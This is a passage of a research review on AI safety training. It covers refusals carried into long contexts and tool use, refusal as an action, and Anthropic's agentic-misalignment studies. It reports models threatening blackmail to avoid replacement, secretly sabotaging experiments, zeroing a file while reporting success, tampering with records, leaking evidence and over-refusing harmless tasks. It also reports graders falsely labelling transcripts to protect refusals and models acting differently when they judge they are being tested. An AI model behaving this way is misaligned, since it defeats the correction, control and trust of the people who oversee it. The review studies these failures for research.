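Developers could avoid some of the cost of long examples by reusing judgements made about short ones. Meta reported in 2024 that preference training Llama 3 on short examples alone did not harm its long-context performance, provided the earlier supervised stage had made the model good at long-context tasks. This result concerns ability, and does not establish that a preference for refusing also carries over to long contexts.

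Newer methods try to transfer preferences directly from short contexts to long ones. *LongPO* (2025) uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one written with a short context and the other with a long context. It then trains the model to prefer the short-context response when given the long context. This needs no outside annotators because the model's own short-context responses serve as the preferred examples. Another term in the loss limits how far the model can move from its short-context version.

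*SoLoPO* (2025) splits the work into preference training on short contexts and an alignment step. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ in context $x$, the alignment step reduces the difference

$$\big|\,r(x_{\text{short}}, y) - r(x_{\text{long}}, y)\,\big|.$$

A variant that does this only for preferred responses consistently beat ordinary preference training on long-context tasks, with less data and computation.

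For the payroll email from the first section, the preferred response in the short chat is a refusal. The alignment step would push the model to favour that refusal just as strongly after tens of thousands of tokens of tool results, and annotators would have to judge the request only once. But both methods aim at general long-context performance, so it is unclear how well they would preserve refusals. They also assume that the right response is the same in both contexts. This is true of the payroll email, but not of a farewell letter requested after the user has expressed despair for an hour.

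### Refusals taught without tools

With tools, the question is whether a model that learns to refuse in words also learns not to make harmful calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models with a single tool that fetches a web page. The user gave a web address and asked the model to use the page for something harmful. Before further training, the models called the tool on 8% to 90% of 296 such requests. They also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the cases where they made the harmful call.

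On average, 74.5% of the responses that followed a call to fetch a page were harmful, although fetching a page does little harm by itself and a moderator might need to read the page to classify it. Giving six of the models a safety warning and a tool description that discouraged unsafe use reduced harmful calls only from 57% to 43% on average.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. No example contained a tool definition, call or result. The test used different harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the models called the tool. Before fine-tuning, every model called it on at least 95% of the harmless requests.

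| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points in the first three models, which still made nearly all the harmless calls. Training on plain-text refusals can therefore carry over to tool calls, even with a tiny dataset. But the same training made Llama 3.2 3B skip about a fifth of its harmless calls, stopped Granite and Mistral 7B from calling the tool at all, and left Qwen producing repeated tool-call tokens.

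The failures may have occurred because every training example, even the harmless ones, ended in prose. Some models may have learned to answer every request in prose, and examples of harmless tool calls would guard against that. The researchers also used one training recipe and one random seed for every model, so a different learning rate or a second run might have given different results.

Another of their experiments may help explain why some models did better. The researchers found each model's refusal direction in contexts without tools, then pushed the activations along it as the model decided whether to call a tool. Compared with a push in a random direction, this lowered harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised them by 12 in Qwen. The three models where training worked rank in the same order by how much they improved. Text-only training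 may carry over best when refusing in words and withholding a call depend on the same internal state, though three models are too few to establish this.

A model can also give harmful answers from memory, so a drop in tool calls doesn't necessarily mean a drop in harm. Before training, Mistral 7B had the lowest call rate of the seven models on harmful requests, at 7.8%, but it gave harmful answers to 59.5% of them without calling the tool.

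### Refusals taught with tools

Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSafety*, put tools into the safety data itself. They had GPT-4o play the user, the agent and the tools, and kept 14,290 examples, all ending in a refusal:

- In 5,668 examples, the user asks for something harmful.
- In 4,311, the request is harmless but the tool returns harmful text.
- In another 4,311, the harmful text arrives at the end of a run of two to five steps.

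They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 200,000 ordinary tool-use examples, with and without this safety data. All figures in the table are percentages. The harm score measures how much of the harmful tasks the model completed, so lower is better.

| Measure | Llama, without | Llama, with | Qwen, without | Qwen, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful AgentHarm tasks refused | 10.8 | 76.1 | 18.2 | 86.9 |
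| Harm score on those tasks | 36.4 | 5.1 | 35.4 | 7.4 |
| Refusals after harmful text arrives mid-run | 0.6 | 77.3 | 1.7 | 96.5 |
| Accuracy on ordinary function calls | 44.5 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 43.6 |

These gains are large, and performance on ordinary tool use fell by less than one point. The gains also carried over to new tools. No tool in AgentHarm shared a name with one in the training set, and about 10 of the 75 had no close counterpart there. By comparison, a safety prompt raised refusal of the AgentHarm tasks to only 37.5% for Llama and 28.4% for Qwen.

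The number of steps in the training examples seems to matter. Xie and colleagues also trained both models on ToolAlign, an earlier dataset without multi-step examples. These versions refused 82% and 98% of openly harmful single-step requests, but only 14% and 36% when harmful text arrived partway through a longer run. ToolAlign is also less varied than ToolSafety and about a quarter of its size, so the lack of multi-step examples may not explain the whole difference.

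Over-refusal depended on how much ordinary data was in the mix. With 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, Llama refused 14.8% of harmless tasks. With ten times as many of each, it refused 2.3%, and its harm score on the harmful tasks fell from 8.6% to 5.0%. The ratio was the same in both cases, so the number of ordinary examples must matter too. Xie and colleagues recommend no more than 20 ordinary examples for every safety example, and their own main mix has about 14.

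The improvement looks smaller beside the original chat model. AgentHarm reported that Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks. After Xie and colleagues trained it on ordinary tool use alone, it refused 10.8%, and adding the safety data raised this to only 76.1%. The comparison is rough, because the original model was much worse at using tools and the two teams' setups may differ. But it suggests that the gap between chat and tool use can arise when a developer teaches a model to use tools with examples in which it always complies, and the model learns to comply whenever it has tools.

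The trained Llama model's low harm score also partly reflects incompetence. In 62% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse, the model failed to extract the right details from the request and pass them to the right tools. A more capable model with the same refusal rate could do more damage.

Some of the added refusals may be undesirable. In one training example, a user asks an agent to extract the text from an image for editing. The agent finds that the text is hostile to immigrants and refuses to share it. Under the OpenAI rules described earlier, the agent should normally return text that the user supplied. The high refusal rates after harmful tool results therefore measure obedience to a strict rule, and some developers would count many of those refusals as errors. The 2.3% over-refusal rate does not include these refusals because it was measured on harmless tasks without harmful tool results.

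An agent should ignore malicious instructions hidden in tool results and finish the user's task, so a similar objection applies here. The refusal rate in such cases rose from 0.6% to 76.7% in Llama and 94.2% in Qwen.

### Refusal as an action

In all these experiments, a model can still refuse in words and make the tool call anyway. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a training method that makes refusal a tool call. At each step the model writes a plan and, if it chooses, a safety check. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives its final answer, or calls the refusal tool, which ends the run and prevents any further action.

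The training uses reinforcement learning on a set of about 2,000 agent tasks. The model attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares the attempts in pairs. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i,j) + r_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}},$$

where $P(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The format term rewards well-formed output, and the length term penalises turns of more than 400 tokens. Comparing whole attempts helps to distinguish a model that refuses immediately from one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before stopping. Both end in a refusal, so a judge that scores each attempt separately may miss the difference.

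The table gives results before and after training, in per cent. The first two columns come from AgentHarm. The third is the refusal rate on harmful tasks minus the rate on harmless ones, the measure $S$ used earlier for long contexts. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless tasks.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference | Harmless completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
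| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 61 → 72 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 73 → 66 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 51 → 69 | 78 → 91 |

Only Qwen2.5 clearly became safer, with its harm score falling by half. Phi-4 refused fewer harmful tasks than before, but it also refused fewer harmless ones, nearly half of which it had previously turned down, so it became much better at telling the two apart. Qwen3 became slightly worse at this distinction because its refusals of harmless tasks rose more than its refusals of harmful ones. But it completed almost twice as many of the other harmless tasks, mainly because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning.

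An example in the paper suggests how the judge could encourage over-refusal. A user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge ranked an attempt that found and read a relevant file highest, but it ranked a refusal above two attempts that answered from general knowledge. The reward therefore favoured refusing this harmless request over answering it cautiously, although the judge's instructions said not to reward such refusals.

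Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for Qwen2.5.

| Version | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87 | 15 | 72 |
| Separate scores instead of paired comparisons | 79 | 10 | 69 |
| No separate safety check | 59 | 7 | 52 |

The researchers call paired comparisons essential, but most of their advantage here disappears once refusals of harmless requests are subtracted. The safety check made a larger difference, but it cannot explain every result, because after training Qwen3 wrote a separate check on only 0.1% of its turns.

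Some of the benefit is available without training. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the same loop and refusal tool through their prompts, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 31% to 7% and GPT-5's fell from 11% to 6%, but they refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks, respectively. Training also helped somewhat with privacy, which was outside its subject. In a test on agent tasks, the share of runs that leaked sensitive information fell from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4, though Phi-4 also became less helpful.

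All these tool-using examples are short. Those in ToolSafety average 271 tokens, and Agarwal and colleagues capped prompts at 2,000 tokens and responses at 5,000. LongSafety has long contexts but no tool calls. OpenAI trained its long-running model at the length where it had failed but published no figures, so these experiments don't show what happens when a tool call comes after 60,000 tokens of earlier work. Adding tool definitions to chats that never use them is an easier partial step, because it changes the format without requiring a working environment.

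### Safety gains under later training

Developers often continue to train a model for helpfulness after training it to be safe, so the safety gains need to last through the later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether they do on 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't state the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked for the dose.

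Plaut trained four open models with direct preference optimisation, first on pairs of runs that differed in safety and then on pairs that differed in helpfulness. Let $T_S$ be the safety score after safety training alone, $T_H$ the score after helpfulness training alone and $T_{SH}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that persists is

$$\frac{T_{SH} - T_H}{T_S - T_H}.$$

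With invented scores of 2.5 for $T_S$, 1.0 for $T_H$ and 2.26 for $T_{SH}$, the share is $1.26/1.5 = 84\%$. The average in the experiment was also 84% at both training strengths Plaut tried, with individual results ranging from 64% to slightly over 100%. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

Safety and helpfulness consistently moved in opposite directions. Across all the training runs, the change in one accounted for 77% of the variation in the change in the other. Even training on both goals together only produced another compromise. It was possible to achieve both, since GPT-5.1 scored well on each, and an agent could often do so by gathering information before it acted. Plaut had far fewer training pairs for the combined goal, which may be why the models did not learn this approach.

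A less encouraging explanation for the persistence result is that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would have left any earlier behaviour largely intact. Plaut considers this unlikely but cannot rule it out. The study also covers only one benchmark and one training method.

In ToolSafety, ordinary tool training seems to have removed most of Llama's refusals on AgentHarm, which is a reason not to rely on earlier safety training to persist when the aim is to refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 examples of ordinary tool use, while Plaut used roughly 10,000 to 13,000 preference pairs and mostly measured care with legitimate requests. Either difference could explain why safety survived in Plaut's study but not in ToolSafety. Until someone tests both refusal of harmful requests and care with legitimate ones under the same later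 training, mixing refusals into the tool-use data is the more cautious choice.

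## Teaching reasons and varying the training environments

Refusal training prepares a model for harmful requests and harmful text, but an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. When researchers at Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude, a dataset of advice given in ordinary chats worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the agent tests. They also found that adding unused tool definitions to chat data helped. Their results are therefore evidence both for and against the view that safety data has to resemble deployment.

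### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the main scenario, a model named Alex oversees a company's email and can send messages without approval. Its system prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests. From the emails, it learns that the company is adopting a global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it that afternoon with a model that shares the new outlook. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair.

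Nobody in the scenario suggests blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic calls it agentic misalignment when a model working as an agent deliberately chooses a harmful action by itself. The researchers also tested each motive separately. The last column of the table covers runs in which the model faces no threat, but a rival company that shares its goal asks it for confidential blueprints. All figures are percentages of runs.

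| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

When models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, leaked a document. These motives therefore caused the behaviour. Directly instructing Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate only to 37%.

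These rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in real companies, because the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave and removed harmless alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Artificial scenarios could also understate the problem. When the researchers told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested and 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real.

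The format gap does not apply neatly to this failure, because the model has to recognise that its own plan is wrong and there is no harmful request to move from a chat into an agent's context.

### A gap in the safety training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last explanation. Claude 4's safety data consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and its pretraining data included science fiction in which AIs behave badly. On this account, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

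In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is what one would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen. The early plateau suggests that training on more chats of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

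The evidence that the behavior did not spread from other tasks is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that improvements made before reinforcement learning survived it, but that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it does not show what large amounts of training on coding or mathematics would have done. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. This makes the gap plausible in general but does not establish it for Claude 4.

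### Near-copies of the test and advice in chats

The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios structured like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of such scenarios, called honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

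Next, the researchers changed how the model explained itself. They generated the transcripts with a system prompt that told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. The misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%.

In two of the published transcripts, the AI behaves well, but it explains much more of the reason in the one generated with the added prompt. Without the prompt, an AI that assesses damage to ships rejects sabotaging a competitor, but most of its reasoning is about vessel safety and repair times. With the prompt, an AI considers whether to alter performance data, recognizes this as falsifying records, and plans to object openly to the unfair measure that put it in this position.

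The third dataset, "difficult advice", was further from the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, which the researchers chose at random, a security architect at a power grid says that automated attacks are moving faster than staff can approve countermeasures. The architect asks how much of the network a program should be allowed to affect without approval. Claude declines to name a figure because the decision needs people who know the grid. It suggests letting software take easily reversible steps immediately, while requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt the supply.

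| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

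The figure of about 1% for difficult advice comes from the researchers' statement that the final rewrite reduced misbehaviour 19-fold. Their introduction says the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, but this difference matters little compared with the fall from 22%.

In the final rewrite, Claude received each conversation with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave, and revised the answer to fit that part better. Without this step, the advice data had almost no effect. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. The benefit therefore depended on what the answers contained, not just on the chat format or the topic of ethical dilemmas.

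The advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on near-copies had not helped. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's good score on blackmail was also partly fragile. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

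Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence of good behaviour in general, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the test and later models may have seen descriptions of the scenario in pretraining. The experiments in the table avoid the pretraining problem because Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which repeats the blackmail and espionage scenarios with newer models, concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

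### Documents and stories

If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, changing that should help. Kutasov and colleagues further trained a base model on generated documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, that discuss Claude's constitution. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned the model on a small set of general chats. With a large collection that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% baseline is higher than the 22% above because it measures only blackmail and comes from a different starting model, so the two results do not show which method is better.

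Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was written to match the tests. They narrated a character's reasons and state of mind, including how it set boundaries or handled criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

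Format mattered here too, but documents, the format furthest from deployment, worked best. When the researchers turned the same documents into chats in which a user asked about Claude's values and Claude answered, the model learned the facts of the constitution less well. They suggest that models have already learned to take in facts from documents, whereas training on chats about unfamiliar facts may teach the assistant to make things up.

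OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) had less success with documents. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, and a second copy on documents in which they choose the wrong one. Both copies, and a third trained on neither set, then went through reasoning training without any safety training. Their average results on tests of agents did not differ significantly. On most of the chat tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies trained on them did at least as well as the third. The documents may therefore have worked mainly by making AI behaviour more prominent to the model as a subject.

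Blackmail was one of the exceptions, where the model that had read about good AIs did better than the other two. Anthropic's headline figure for documents also comes from a blackmail test, so the two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. But Anthropic also reports gains on its broader assessment. Its documents described one character in detail, and the company then added chat training. Either difference could explain why its gains spread further.

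### Unused tools and varied system prompts

The experiment most relevant to context format used reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some initial fine-tuning, and trained it in several mixes of environments, which supply prompts and score the model's responses. The simple environments contained a harmful request, or an attempt to trick the model into complying, with a short system prompt or none.

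To vary the environments, the researchers added tool definitions and longer, more diverse system prompts but kept every user message the same. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation. The model therefore learned to respond well in contexts that looked more like an agent's, but it got no practice working as an agent.

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* states that this training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment". The results section describes a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly scores on the honeypot tests rose during training. The wording in the results section is the safer guide because it describes the comparison with simple environments alone. The text gives no figures for the size of the gain, and faster learning does not necessarily lead to a better final score.

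It is also unclear which change helped, because the tool definitions and system prompts changed together. Some of the new system prompts included attempts to justify the harmful request, such as circumstances in which helping would be acceptable, so they made the task harder as well as more varied. Still, tool definitions are a plausible cause, since merely making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested. Testing each change separately would show how much each contributed.

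### Why chats changed what agents did

The environment experiment suggests that safety data should look more like deployment, yet the advice data worked without any tools. Part of the explanation is that the advice data differed from the tests in format, but the researchers had built it around the same moral problem. They began by describing the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked Claude which principles in the constitution were relevant. The architect's question about the power grid and Alex's plan to stop its replacement both raise the question of whether an AI should bypass human control to achieve a good result.

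That partly explains the transfer, but not why the final rewrite mattered so much. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model learned ethical reasoning from the better answers, not just which action to choose. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation in the visible answer, since none of this data included hidden thinking before the reply.

A small experiment supports the idea that teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour helps the behaviour spread to other contexts. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects.

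| Training examples | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers after an irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed answers after "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The stated rule worked best, but a sentence unrelated to boxes produced much of the gain. The researchers cannot explain this. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore come from adding any text.

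This makes the length of the answers a serious alternative explanation for Anthropic's result. An answer that works through an ethical problem is probably longer than one that does not. The total amount of text cannot explain the result, because 3 million tokens of advice worked better than 30 million tokens of near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues also got similar results when they repeated some of their comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, but this did not equalise the length of each answer.

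De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to a fair control when they trained a model to show concern for animals. One set of training answers justified its recommendations with animal welfare, and another gave the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the welfare reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions. Since both sets contained explanations, this suggests that the content of the explanations matters more than their length, at least for a small model and a simple trait. A similar version of the advice data, with equally long answers that argued only from practicality, would test Anthropic's explanation directly.

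Teaching reasons does not always help. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, a commitment to America. The three models differed little on tests of misbehaviour and honesty. On the agentic misalignment test, the two models given no substantive reason did slightly worse than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the third did about the same. But the third constitution used a single, rather strained justification for every rule, which is very different from providing thousands of worked examples of ethical judgement. All three constitutions also favoured America, which may have worsened the results because serving America is the goal that tempts the model to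 misbehave in Anthropic's main scenario.

The rewrite may also have improved the answers in ways that go beyond any stated reason. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 agent runs containing only tool calls and their results, with no written reasoning, then tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

| Training runs | Leaks |
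|---|---|
| No further training | 4.6% |
| Runs with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same runs with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Runs generated as harmless by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Runs generated as harmless by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful actions made no difference, so something in the remaining steps must have caused the effect. Dixit used a single test prompt, which limits how far the figures apply, but the result fits the small gain from Anthropic's near-copies, where the researchers selected transcripts by whether the final action was good. It also suggests that the model writing the data, and the instructions it is given, can leave traces throughout an answer, and rewriting with the constitution in view may have left good ones.

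Good answers to hard questions might teach the model what sort of character it has, and that character might then govern how it uses tools. The effect of the name Claude and the success of the stories both support this explanation. An independent experiment at OpenAI by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, also supports it. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than one that had the same amount of ordinary training. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. One of the tests it improved on measures deceptive use of tools, which the conversations had not covered.

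In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Giving health advice and not cheating on a programming test have little in common except the kind of assistant that would do both well, so this is strong evidence that training conversations can shape behaviour broadly.

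However, a model may not have a single, settled character. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The explanations also overlap, since an answer that gives good reasons also displays good character. Changing only the final rewrite lowered the rate from 19% to about 1%, which is strong evidence that the content of the answers matters. It does not yet show whether the reasons, the character or some less visible quality caused the drop.

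Behaviour learned from good answers can also fade. De la Fuente and Conmy took two public Qwen models that other researchers had trained to behave better on the agentic misalignment test, then continued training them on harmless general examples. At its worst point, the model trained only on example answers had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the model first trained on documents about the intended values. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is consistent with Anthropic's finding that documents and example answers work best together.

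### Other failures in newer models

Kutasov and colleagues do not present their methods as a complete solution. They ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently. They do not fully understand why training on documents taught the constitution better than training on chats. Their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful actions in others.

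Lynch and colleagues went looking for such situations in the summer of 2026. They tested models from six developers, including successors of those that had blackmailed, in new simulated deployments:

- A research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved, and can secretly alter it.
- A company founder asks an agent for help that would hide a suspicious payment from investors.
- An agent believes that its employer is misreporting a safety result, and could send confidential evidence to outsiders.

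The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model misbehaved. In an "open" intervention, the model stopped or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open intervention | Tampering with records | Leak to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
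| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a required experiment file with zeros, so that the work appeared to succeed while doing nothing. It reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes deleted the record of the payment, sometimes refused to help, and sometimes warned the investors without the founder's knowledge.

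The table should not be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it on particular models, so a model with a low count may have faced a version that did not target its weaknesses. With only 20 runs, even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test during 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, far more often than output from other developers' models.

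Claude Opus 4.5 was the first production model to benefit from all the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. It leaked nothing itself in these 20 runs. But in an earlier version of the scenario, the software blocked the model's email to outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, explained how she could reach outside researchers and helped her word the message. A test that counted only the model's own leaks would not have recorded this as a failure.

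The result that fits least well with the idea of teaching reasons comes from a fourth scenario, in which models graded other models. Each transcript showed an AI refusing an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The grader had to report whether the AI had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. Lynch and colleagues varied only the prompt's description of what would happen to the labels. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels.

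| Grader | A correct label would discourage refusal | A wrong label would discourage refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 3.3 |

For the right-hand column, the prompt said that training would discourage whatever the grader labelled as compliance, so a wrong label would no longer have protected the refusal. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence changed the labels. When a correct label would have discouraged refusal, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1%. However, the researchers had selected refusals that Claude models tend to find morally important, so other models might do worse on subjects that matter more to them.

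A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. Declining is acceptable because the people running the training can see that a label is missing. But when the researchers kept the original definition and explicitly offered the option to decline, the Claude graders still gave wrong labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

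In their written reasoning, some graders acknowledged that the AI had refused, argued on ethical grounds that its refusal was right, and then falsely reported that it had not refused in order to protect it. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether training on such ethical reasoning makes false reports more likely. Comparing graders trained with and without the difficult advice data would test this directly.
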